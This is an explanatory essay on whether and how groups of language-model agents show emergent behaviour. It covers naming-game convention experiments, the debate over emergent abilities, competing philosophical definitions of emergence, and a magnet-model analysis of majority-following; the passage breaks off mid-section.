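# Emergence in large groups of AI agents: what counts as emergent and how to measure it

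## The question and the ideas it rests on

Emergence occurs when a group of interacting parts shows patterns that the parts do not show individually. Scientists have long studied it in magnets, ant trails and traffic jams, and some now look for it in groups of AI agents. An agent here is a language model run in a loop. It receives observations as text and responds with an action or a message, which changes what it or another agent receives next. When many agents interact, they may settle on shared words, follow majorities or divide up work without being told to. Whether such behaviour counts as emergent depends on what produced it, which is harder to determine for language models than for ants.

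Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) give a simple example in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They set up groups of 24 agents, each group running on a single language model. At every step, their program drew two agents at random and asked each for one letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent then saw what its partner had chosen. The instructions didn't mention a group or how partners were picked. Most pairs failed at first, as expected, since two agents that pick blindly from ten letters match one time in ten. Eventually, almost every agent gave the same letter in every game. Three of the four models tested reached this point within fifteen rounds; the fourth and least advanced, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer.

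Each agent learned about the game from its prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The prompt contained the rules, the required answer format and a memory of the agent's last five games, which listed its own letter, its partner's letter, the result and the points for each game. All 24 agents used the same model, which did not change during the experiment, but each had its own memory. Because the model draws its answers partly at random, even two agents with the same memory could answer differently.

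The population is the whole set of agents. One can describe it by listing what every agent has in memory, or by a macro variable, which is a single quantity for the group. The natural macro variable in this experiment is the success rate, the probability that a pair matches at a given moment, which climbs from about 0.1 to nearly 1. No agent's memory contains the success rate, and very different sets of memories can produce the same one. When people say that "the group agreed", they mean the macro variable.

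### Self-organisation and emergence

Writers often use "self-organisation" and "emergence" interchangeably. Self-organisation is the rise of order in a group through interaction among its members, without a central controller. Emergence concerns the relation between the group and its parts. In *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, De Wolf and Holvoet (2005) call a pattern emergent only if it is coherent at the level of the whole, arises from interactions, and is new relative to the parts, meaning that no part holds an explicit representation of it.

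Emergence and self-organisation can each occur without the other. Suppose every agent in a team has the same finished seating plan in its prompt, and the agents negotiate until all of them sit where the plan puts them. The team organised itself, because order increased and nobody was in charge. But nothing emerged on De Wolf and Holvoet's definition, because every agent had the pattern from the start. Their example of emergence without self-organisation is a gas that fills a certain volume. The volume is emergent because it results from the attraction and repulsion between particles, and no single particle has it. The gas does not self-organise because it is in a stationary state, where particles trade places but the amount of order stays the same.

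The letter game looks like a case of both, because order rose, no agent directed the others, and no prompt contained the outcome. We can be fairly confident that no individual ant carries a map of the trail, but it is harder to rule out the equivalent for a language model. The model was trained on an enormous amount of text, quite possibly including descriptions of games like this one, and the prompt does not show what it learned from that text.

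Some of the disagreement also comes from the observer's point of view. Green (2023), in *Emergence in complex networks of simple agents*, calls emergence partly a matter of "the eye of the beholder", because random local variation can hide a pattern that shows up only at large scale. Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong emergence by whether the pattern could be worked out from complete knowledge of the parts.

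### The "emergent abilities" of single models

In AI, "emergent" also has a meaning unrelated to groups. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small ones. One of its examples is three-digit addition. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when the score rose sharply. Wei and colleagues took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which researchers who study complex systems also cite.

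The reply came a year later. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer will record a score of p⁵, whereas the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p). Let p improve steadily with size:

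| Chance of getting each digit right | Score if all five must be right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The ability seems to appear suddenly in the middle column but to improve gradually in the right-hand one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

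Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that partial credit also distorts results, since a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when researchers train the same small model many times, the results fall into two separate clusters, good and bad, even under a continuous score, so some jumps are probably real.

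For groups of agents, the dispute matters mainly as a warning about scoring. Wei and colleagues varied the size of one model, while the letter game keeps the model fixed and lets copies of it interact, so evidence of one kind of emergence is not evidence of the other. But the same scoring problem can occur in both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that any quantity that changes gradually will seem to jump if one records only whether it has passed a threshold. A researcher who counts a group as having reached "consensus" once 95% of its agents agree has set such a threshold, and should check how the percentage itself changed before reporting a sudden transition.

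### Three questions that need different evidence

"Was it emergent?" bundles together questions that can have different answers for the same group.

A group's final agreement doesn't show whether interaction produced it, because agents can agree without interacting. If the 24 agents never exchanged anything and each picked blindly among ten letters, the chance that all of them would pick the same one is about 1 in 10²³. So if agents do pick blindly when alone, something must have coordinated them. But Ashery and colleagues also ran the game with the full alphabet, where groups kept settling on "A" and agents with empty memories already chose "A" overwhelmingly. If a lone agent picks "A" 99 times in 100 (an invented figure), all 24 will agree in 79% of trials without a single exchange. This is the rival explanation, that copies of one model act alike. Telling it apart from interaction requires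 a single-agent baseline, which is the behaviour of one agent tested alone before any interaction. It may also require a null model, which is a simulated or reshuffled version of the group with the supposed cause removed. Similarity among agents also has practical consequences, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* lists preventing correlated failures among similar agents as a research priority.

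The design of the task can also explain part of the result. In the letter game, an agent loses 35 points per game on average when agents pick blindly from ten letters, and gains 100 when they all agree. The prompt told agents to maximise their own points and encouraged them to consider the history of play. As Ashery and colleagues stress, it gave no reward for agreement across the group. But partners changed at random, so the design in effect made consensus the only way for every agent to match every time. It left open which letter would win and how the agents would come to agree on it, and interaction has to explain those parts of the result.

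Human steering can also be mistaken for emergence. In the laboratory, the experimenters set the rules and did not take part in the play. On an open network, people write the instructions for their own agents, and a person may have told an agent to post what later passes for spontaneous behaviour. De Wolf and Holvoet allow a self-organising system to take in data from outside, but not control instructions, and they insist on first defining where the system ends. A movement that owners start among their agents is therefore self-organised, by people and agents together, if the owners count as part of the system, but imposed from outside if only the agents do.

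A separate question is whether the form of the pattern was already in the training data. Researchers have published on the letter game, which they call the naming game, since the 1990s, so a model may have read how it ends. Group behaviour is an inherited pattern if each agent had already learned its form in training. Data leakage is the more specific case in which the training data contain the very scenario or results later used to test the model. An inherited pattern can still depend on interaction, just as the members of a choir have to listen to one another to stay together even when they already know the song. So even a well-run control that removes communication cannot show that a pattern is new. Showing that requires finding out what the model already knows and observing the group in situations that its training is unlikely to have covered.

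Training also raises the standard of proof in a second way. Berti and colleagues describe a distinction by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell between structure that arises from simple, uniform components following local rules, as in physics, and structure that arises in systems trained on complex inputs. In a trained system, impressive large-scale behaviour is weak evidence of emergence, because so much structure went in through training. Krakauer and colleagues were writing about the inside of a single model, but the point seems to hold at least as strongly for a group of such models.

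The final question is whether one can explain the pattern agent by agent. A new pattern produced by interaction may still follow straightforwardly from what each agent does. Shamim Quadir (2026), in a release from City St George's, University of London, describes a follow-up to the letter game in which agents chose between words with social meaning. For the pair "her" and "his", lone agents from four different models had nearly identical preferences. In groups, two of the models converged on "her" and the other two on "his", which testing a lone agent once would not have predicted.

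The dispositions of individual agents may still help explain the group's outcome. An agent's disposition is what it tends to do in every situation it may meet, including those that other agents create. A first choice with an empty memory is only one such situation. Models that look alike at that point may well differ in what they do after two failures and a success. The "her" and "his" result shows that first choices are a poor guide to what groups do, but further tests are needed to find out whether complete dispositions would be a better one.

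### Mutual information

These questions are about how strongly an agent's letter depends on its partner's, or how strongly the group's outcome depends on a lone agent's preference. The usual measure of such dependence is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Start with uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of it, because one yes-or-no answer settles the matter. In general the uncertainty of a variable X, its entropy, is

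H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. A fair coin gives 1 bit and a coin with two heads gives 0. The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty about X minus what remains once Y is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

If Y is a second coin, tossed separately, seeing it does not help predict the first, and the mutual information is 0. If the second coin always matches the first, seeing it reveals the first, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it matches nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

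Mutual information detects dependence, whatever its source. If two people in separate rooms watch the same coin toss on a screen and each write down the result, their notes share a full bit even though the two have never communicated. Mutual information is 0 when there is no uncertainty to reduce, so two double-headed coins have none, even though they always agree.

Both limits matter for agents. The preprint of the letter-game study, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), reports results for games with only two options. When the options were F and J, the group settled on F in 24 of 40 runs. Across those runs, an observer has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about an agent's final letter. Seeing that letter reveals the final letter of any other agent in the same run, so the mutual information between the two letters is also 0.97 bits. When the options were Q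 and M, the group settled on M in all 40 runs, and the same calculation gives 0. But lone agents had shown no statistically significant preference between Q and M, so interaction seems to have had a large effect. The mutual information between final letters misses this effect because the letters never varied. Detecting it would require comparing things that do vary, such as the letter a partner has just played and the letter the agent plays next.

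## Definitions of emergence and what each would count

People who disagree about whether a group of agents shows emergence are often using different definitions. Physicists have mostly asked why large systems need their own descriptions, while philosophers have asked whether the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts. Their definitions overlap but don't count all the same cases as emergent, as three examples show.

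The glider comes from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. All the cells update at the same time, each according to its eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours were alive one step earlier, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally, even though none of the rules is about movement.

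In the orchestrated team, an orchestrator, which is a program or lead agent, splits up a task and assigns one agent to plan, another to write code and another to test it. In the learned crash, agents trade shares in a simulated market. All of them learned how crashes unfold from accounts in their training data, and when the price dips they sell, as the traders in those accounts did.

### A simpler description of the whole

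Anderson's "More Is Different" is the usual starting point, although *Emergence* (2025) points out that the paper does not contain the word "emergence" and that Anderson first used the term in print in 1981. He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that one could work out from those laws how large systems behave. His main concern was broken symmetry. For example, the laws governing a magnet's atoms favour no direction, yet the magnet as a whole points one way. Similarly, the points system in the letter game treats all letters alike, yet the group settles on one.

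Anderson's essay offers no test for deciding new cases, but Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) derive one from it in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They take "different" to mean that the large system has new variables and rules, which let one ignore most details of the parts. For example, tracking water molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of each one, while fluid dynamics predicts the water's behavior from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Krakauer and colleagues hold that any claim of emergence requires, at minimum, a shorter description that stays predictive, though this description need not appear suddenly.

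The glider meets this condition easily. From its position, direction and phase, one can predict that in 400 steps it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal if nothing gets in its way, without tracking individual cells.

The orchestrated team also has a short description, such as "planning finished, coding under way". But Krakauer and colleagues observe that every engineered system hides its details like this, and that people rarely call such systems emergent, since someone designed them to behave as they do. They contrast this with quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure although nobody designed, trained or selected it to. So whether a system counts as emergent also depends on how it came to have its short description.

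The learned crash is hard to classify because of that history. Krakauer and colleagues call emergence from simple parts "knowledge-out" and emergence in trained or evolved systems "knowledge-in", and they allow for both. A flock of birds is a knowledge-in case, since evolution shaped every bird, but three local habits (keep your distance, align with your neighbours, stay close) explain how the flock avoids obstacles. In such cases they ask for an account of the local mechanism as well as the global pattern. If extensive training has in effect programmed the global pattern, they would hardly call it emergent.

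A crash that every agent reproduces from memory seems to fall under that exclusion. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when one agent's sales lower the price and the lower price triggers another agent's sales, because then there is a local mechanism to describe.

### Carroll and Parola's classification

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, make the idea of a predictive summary precise. Let *a* be the complete state of the parts and E_α the rule that moves it forward one step. Let Φ be the map that turns a state of the parts into a state of the whole, and E_β a rule that moves the whole forward. The higher-level theory emerges from the lower-level one if

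Φ(E_α(*a*)) = E_β(Φ(*a*)).

Running the parts forward and then summarising them gives the same result as summarising them first and running the summary forward. The two results only need to match approximately, or with some known probability.

Most summaries of a group can't predict their own future values. Imagine two groups playing the letter game, each with half its agents about to choose F and half about to choose J. In one group every agent remembers a single match, and in the other every agent remembers five. The share choosing F is 50% in both, but the agents that remember five matches may well be slower to switch. If so, the share alone doesn't predict its own future, and the equation would also need to include something about the agents' memories.

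Carroll and Parola then sort the cases by how the whole relates to its parts:

| Type | How the whole relates to the parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lower level has no separate parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a | Each large object is a bundle of particular parts, and a short formula gives its state | The Earth's centre of mass |
| 1b | The same, but one has to list which arrangements count | A glider |
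| 2 | Some quantities belong to the whole and to no local bundle of parts | A treaty between countries |
| 3 | Some quantities at the higher level do not depend on the state of the parts | Consciousness, on some theories |

The price in the learned crash depends on traders across the market, so it is Type 2 if its past predicts its future well enough. The orchestrated team looks like Type 1a, because each role belongs to one agent and the assignment is easy to write down. The classification doesn't depend on whether somebody planned the outcome, so it includes this team, which Krakauer and colleagues would leave out.

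### Derivable only by simulation

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a state of the whole system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". The external conditions include the starting state, anything that enters from outside, and the result of every chance event. A language model's random choice of words therefore doesn't rule out weak emergence, since someone with a record of the random draws could still carry out the derivation.

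His best example is a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino. It throws off gliders and debris in all directions, and the only known way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

A lone glider fails Bedau's test because its whole future follows from its four-step cycle. That same shortcut makes the glider's motion a good example of emergence for Krakauer and colleagues. Whether a random grid will soon produce a glider usually passes Bedau's test. The two definitions can agree on other cases, such as how often gliders soon appear across many random grids. One can measure this frequency by running the grids, then state it as a simple law about grids in general. The law is a short description of the higher level, as Krakauer and colleagues require, and as far as anyone knows it can't be derived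 from the rules without running them, as Bedau requires.

Bedau's definition of weak emergence doesn't depend on what anyone happens to know. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. But one can rarely prove that no shortcut exists, and Bedau admits that he has no proof for the R pentomino, relying instead on the evidence that nobody has found one. He also accepts that the definition covers a great deal, possibly including a knife's ability to slice bread, and replies that most weakly emergent states are not interesting.

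The breadth of weak emergence is a problem with language models because nobody can tell what even a single agent will write without running the model. If the parts are the numbers inside the model, nearly everything agents do is weakly emergent, including the first message of an agent that has never interacted with another. The definition is useful here only if we take whole agents as the parts, treat their dispositions as given, and ask whether the group's outcome can be predicted from those dispositions without simulating the group.

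The orchestrated team's division of labour can be predicted without a run, since anyone can read it in the prompts. But finding out whether the coder and the tester get stuck in an endless loop of corrections might well require one. Whether the learned crash can be predicted without a run depends on the agents. If each would sell on the fifth day whatever the others did, testing one agent gives the answer for all. If each agent's decision depends on how much the others have sold, running the market may be the only way to find out whether and when it crashes. Bedau's definition doesn't depend on where the agents' dispositions come from, so a crash can be both weakly emergent and an inherited pattern.

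### Why strong emergence is not at issue

The philosopher David Chalmers draws the line between weak and strong emergence somewhat differently. His *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. The 2006 version, *Strong and weak emergence*, adds that the phenomenon must arise from that lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case because, he argues, a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red.

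Others doubt that there are any cases of strong emergence. Bedau finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and of no evident use to science. Carroll and Parola argue that if an accurate theory of the parts correctly predicts how a large collection of them behaves, that behaviour is deducible from the theory. If the prediction is wrong, the theory of the parts was wrong or incomplete. With their Type 3, they try to leave some room for strong emergence by allowing new quantities that have no effect while only a few parts interact.

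None of this needs to be settled for a simulated group of agents. A computer works out every step, so anyone with the program, the model, the starting prompts and the random draws could repeat the run, recover every message and calculate any macro variable defined on the messages. If the agents also read live websites or talk to people, those inputs must be recorded too. Repeating the run would be slow, but it counts as deduction, and Chalmers's definition concerns only whether deduction is possible in principle. The run may leave open whether the agents are conscious, but it completely determines what they do, including any conventions or crashes.

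A simulation can still look as if the whole were acting on the parts. In the learned crash, an agent sells when it sees that the price has fallen, so the market seems to affect its members, but the program computed that price from earlier trades. Carroll and Parola call such cases "counterfeit downward causation". They also suggest that something like Type 3 might be more natural where the parts are themselves complex, as human beings are. With simulated agents, a plainer explanation for behaviour that appears only in large groups is that tests on one or two agents missed part of their dispositions.

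### The trouble with surprise

Chalmers defines weak emergence very differently from Bedau. He counts a phenomenon as weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. A glider qualifies because someone who knew only the rules for single cells would probably not foresee it. Emergence in this sense depends on what an observer expects, and Chalmers calls emergence "a psychological property" in a note he wrote as a student and attached to the paper.

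Surprise is therefore a bad criterion for experiments. A researcher who has worked on the naming game for twenty years expects the group to agree on a letter, but a newcomer watching the same agents does not. Surprise also wears off, so the same result would count as emergent on the first run but not on the tenth. With language models, it is hard to say what anyone should expect, because, as Krakauer and colleagues point out, that depends on what the training data contained, which is usually unknown. The learned crash might surprise only observers who don't realise that the model's training data described crashes.

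Carroll and Parola replace surprise with the length of the shortest program that computes the map from parts to whole. Behaviour that people find natural once they see it tends to have a short formula, as for the centre of mass, while behaviour they find surprising tends to need a long list of special arrangements, as for the glider. The length is hard to calculate exactly, but it doesn't depend on the audience. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) rejects "unexpectedly getting it right" as a meaning of emergence and instead requires global order that grows from local interaction.

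### Order without a centre

That last requirement is close to the working definition in social physics, which studies human groups with methods from physics. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the letter game, gave this definition when they answered critics of their results in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They speak of emergence when "purely local interactions" lead to coordination across the population without any centralised institution. In the strict version, the incentives must also be local, as in the letter game, and agreement across the group is an unintended consequence.

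The orchestrated team does not meet this definition, because the orchestrator is a central institution. The glider has no centre but also fits the definition poorly, because a few cells moving across a grid do not coordinate the whole population of cells.

Whether the learned crash counts as emergent depends on what the agents can see. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that researchers commonly speak of emergence even when some mechanism adds up the state of the group and reports it back to the members. Strictly, though, such a setup can't show that global coordination came from local incentives alone. A market price is such a mechanism, so if every agent sees it, the crash counts only in the looser sense. If the agents see only offers from their current trading partners, the crash can count in the strict sense, even though all of them learned from their training data how a crash goes.

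The table collects the verdicts. Those on the agent examples apply the definitions to cases that their authors did not discuss.

| Definition | Glider | Orchestrated team | Learned crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer and colleagues | Yes | No, because it is designed | Only if a local mechanism explains it and training did not program it |
| Carroll and Parola | Type 1b | Type 1a | Type 2, if the price predicts its own course |
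| Bedau, weak | Its motion no, its appearance on a random grid usually yes | Roles no, later behaviour perhaps | Yes, if only a run reveals it |
| Chalmers, weak | Yes | No | Depends on the observer |
| Chalmers, strong | No | No | No |
| Social physics, strict | No | No | Only if agents see no group-wide price |

The definitions disagree most about the learned crash. Bedau's definition and the one from social physics consider what happens once the agents start to interact, so a pattern that every agent learned in training can satisfy either. Krakauer and colleagues also consider where the parts got their structure, which seems the better question for language models, though it is much harder to answer. A more recent proposal, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), requires synergy, which perfectly synchronised copies of one agent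 could not provide.

### Are language-model agents too complex for the word?

One can use some of these same ideas to argue that no group of language models could ever show emergence:

1. Emergence is complex behaviour of a whole that results from combining simple parts in simple ways.
2. A language-model agent is not a simple part. It has absorbed an enormous amount of text, including accounts of conventions, markets and crashes.
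3. When the parts already hold so much, the complexity of what the group does may come from them and owe little to how they interact.
4. So "emergence" is the wrong word for what groups of language models do.

The first premise is a definition that Chalmers proposed in the same early note. He wanted to explain why the output of a program in COBOL, an old business programming language, doesn't feel emergent even though the underlying circuits are simple. He suggested that the complexity comes from the structure the programmer put in. The third premise draws on Krakauer and colleagues, who argue that the more information language contains about the world, the weaker claims of emergence become for a model trained on it. They don't draw the argument's conclusion themselves.

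The usual reply is that human beings are complex too. Traders have read about past crashes, yet economists still describe crashes as emergent. Krakauer and colleagues themselves list economies among the knowledge-in systems that have emergent properties, with stock indices as an example. The first premise seems worth giving up, because it would make the word "emergent" wrong for most of the social phenomena people apply it to and, as Chalmers noticed, for many biological ones.

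Green suggests why complex members need not be a problem. People are complex, but in crowds and markets they often follow simple rules. What matters is how much of a member's complexity the interaction uses. One can test this by replacing each agent with a simple rule and checking whether the group still behaves the same way. Earlier research has in effect run this test for the letter game. Models of the naming game with very simple artificial agents reached global agreement long before anyone tried it with language models, so agreement itself does not require complex agents, though which letter wins may depend on their complexity.

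The third premise, that the complexity *may* come from the parts, is also too weak to support the conclusion. We would have to check in each case whether the complexity does come from the parts.

Human traders, however, have different histories, so they are unlikely to all decide independently to sell on the same morning. Copies of one model might well do so, which is why studies of them need a single-agent baseline.

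## Spontaneous agreement and the pull of the majority

In the letter game, agents earned points for matching and remembered their last five games. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, removed both the points and the memory to see whether groups would still agree. The study first circulated in 2024 and appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Its main result is that one number, which describes how a single agent responds to the others, predicts whether the group will reach agreement.

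### Two letters and no reward

De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Each group ran on one model, with its agents initially split evenly between two options. At every step, the program picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the other agents, under random names, and the option each supported. The prompt called the other agents "your friends" and told the agent to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. It contained nothing about agreeing or following the majority, and it left out the agent's own previous choice. A run ended when everyone agreed or when each agent had answered ten times on average.

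The two options appeared in the prompt as the letters k and z. Earlier tests had shown that models strongly prefer some words, such as "yes" over "no", and slightly prefer some letters. So the program kept reshuffling the labels, swapping them with even odds each time. An agent that always answered "k" would therefore support each option about half the time. This largely rules out the rival explanation that the agents agree because copies of one model act alike, since a shared preference for a letter can't line them up behind one option. Unlike in the letter game, the agents end up agreeing on an option rather than a letter, and that option may appear as k in one prompt and z in the next.

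In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did, and Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but had not reached it when the runs ended. A separate simulation started with 150 Llama agents and divided any group that failed to agree into its two camps, which then continued separately. This splitting was a rule of the simulation rather than a decision by the agents. The large group kept splitting, while some of the small ones stayed together, including one of 25 agents that agreed quickly.

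### The majority force

To describe the group, De Marzo and colleagues use the macro variable

m = (N₊ − N₋)/N,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents on each side and N is the total. An even split gives m = 0, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. They then measured how often an agent chose the "plus" side at each value of m, and found that the results lay close to the curve

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

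The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. The number β is the majority force. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option, whatever the others have chosen. If β is very large, the agent almost always joins the majority, even when its lead is tiny.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents are on the plus side, so that m = (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent picks the plus side with probability ½[tanh(0.4) + 1], or about 0.69. With β = 0.5, the probability is about 0.55. The agent favours the majority in both cases, but the plus side already has 60% of the group, so it grows on average only if agents join it more than 60% of the time. It therefore tends to grow when β = 2 and shrink when β = 0.5.

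The same comparison works for any split. If each agent answers once per unit of time on average, m changes at an average rate of tanh(βm) − m. For a small lead, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the lead grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if β is below 1.

In *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a University of Konstanz release on AlphaGalileo, De Marzo says that all the models followed the same law. But in the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't fit the curve and leaned somewhat against small majorities. Two of five prompt wordings also gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve. The most capable models were more stable, but β is still best understood as describing a model together with a prompt.

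### The magnet model

Physicists already knew this curve from the Curie-Weiss model, perhaps the simplest model of a magnet. It consists of many "spins", each pointing up or down. All the other spins pull on each one equally, while heat makes it flip at random. The probability that a spin points up has the same formula as P(m), with β standing for the inverse of the temperature. A hot magnet has a low β, and its spins cancel out. As it cools below a critical temperature, most of the spins come to point the same way, although nothing in the model favours up or down. This is a phase transition, a change in the character of a whole system as some quantity passes a critical value. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses the same transition to describe debates between language models.

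A group stops drifting when the average answer matches the current state:

m\* = tanh(βm\*).

Up to β = 1, the only solution is m\* = 0, an even split. Above 1, the even split becomes unstable and two new solutions appear, one with a majority on each side. Just above the transition, m\* is roughly √(3(β − 1)), so the majority grows continuously from nothing, though steeply. Solving the equation for a few values of β gives the average size of the minority that remains:

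| β | m\* | Minority in a group of 50 | Minority in a group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 12 | 249 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 4 | 71 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 1 |

A lasting majority is therefore easier to reach than full agreement. With β = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter on average, and a group of 1,000 has about 21. If dissenters came and went independently, the smaller group would be unanimous about a third of the time and the larger group less than a billionth of the time.

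Full agreement becomes likely once the expected minority falls to about one agent. For large β the minority is close to N·e^(−2β), which equals 1 when

β = (ln N)/2.

That is about 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same formula by finding when ordinary random fluctuations are big enough to carry the group from m\* to unanimity. The boundary is rough, and keeping a constant they drop would raise it by about 0.35. Above the boundary, the time needed to agree grows only with the logarithm of N, but below it the time grows exponentially, so a large group would in practice never agree.

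The group of 1,000 with β = 2 would fail a test that requires unanimity, even though about 98% of its agents are on one side.

### How large a group can agree

Even if β stayed the same in every group, the rising threshold would limit how many agents could agree. A model with β = 2 would reach its limit at about 55 agents. In most of the models, β also fell as the list of other agents grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which the falling β meets the rising threshold. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tested.

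Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, generally had larger critical sizes. De Marzo and colleagues compare this with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with about 150 to 200 others. The comparison is weak because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents saw only simple choices.

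All of these models are old by now. The newest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from June 2024. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Their main concern was that conformity can trap a group in a position its members would not otherwise favour, but they also repeated the measurement of β. Because their options had meanings, such as "cats" and "dogs", they added a bias h to the formula:

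P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The curve fitted almost all combinations of model and topic. In three models tested in groups of 20 to 500, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as the groups grew. So the fall in β seems specific to certain models and prompts, and the critical sizes from the earlier study are weak evidence about current models.

### Can agents see a weak majority?

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026), an independent researcher, argues that β fell in the older models because they had trouble perceiving small majorities in long lists. Itkin gave the original prompt to six models and estimated β at different list lengths. Agents followed a strong majority, with three quarters of the list on one side, at every length. In GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, the response to a narrow majority deteriorated as lists grew longer. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and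 GLM-5.2, identified even narrow majorities without error.

Itkin then added the exact count for each side to GPT-4o's prompt, and the model's β stopped falling as the list got longer. If the agents had simply given the majority less weight in large groups, adding the count should not have made such a difference.

De Marzo and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it. They gave the models sequences of up to 501 letters, 40% to 60% of them the same letter, and asked which letter was more common. On the longest sequences, GPT-4o was right 76% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 80%, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly followed majorities. Accuracy didn't drop sharply as the sequences got longer. They concluded that the fall in β came from the social nature of the original prompt.

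The two sets of results are more compatible than the two explanations. When Itkin also asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its β did not fall with length. GPT-4o can apparently find the majority in a long list when asked to, but does so less reliably when asked which opinion it wants to support. Itkin's added count may have worked partly by directing the agent's attention. It also made the prompt longer, and Itkin did not control for either effect separately.

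The critical sizes in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Itkin puts the limit at β = 1, where a lasting majority disappears. Itkin found a constant β of about 1.9 for a DeepSeek model and therefore calls its critical size infinite. By the (ln N)/2 threshold, that model could reach full agreement only in groups of up to about 45. Larger groups would keep about 97% of their agents on one side, which may be enough for many purposes.

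### When agents see only their neighbours

The Curie-Weiss model assumes that everyone responds to everyone else. Physicists use the Ising model for spins that respond only to their neighbours, and *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to agents on a square grid. Each agent sees its neighbours' answers, "yes" or "no", and chooses its own. In the Ising model on a square grid, order appears when the pull between two neighbours, measured relative to the temperature, exceeds about 0.44. If each spin responded to four times the average of the whole group, 0.25 would be enough. Limiting what each member sees makes agreement harder because local clusters can continue to disagree with the rest.

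Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, saw this happen with agents. They placed 36 agents in a network and had them choose red or blue for up to 50 rounds. Each agent saw only its neighbours' colours and had a record of the last ten rounds. Each agent earned £0.20 if the whole network agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if the network agreed on the other colour, and nothing otherwise. In most games, half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue.

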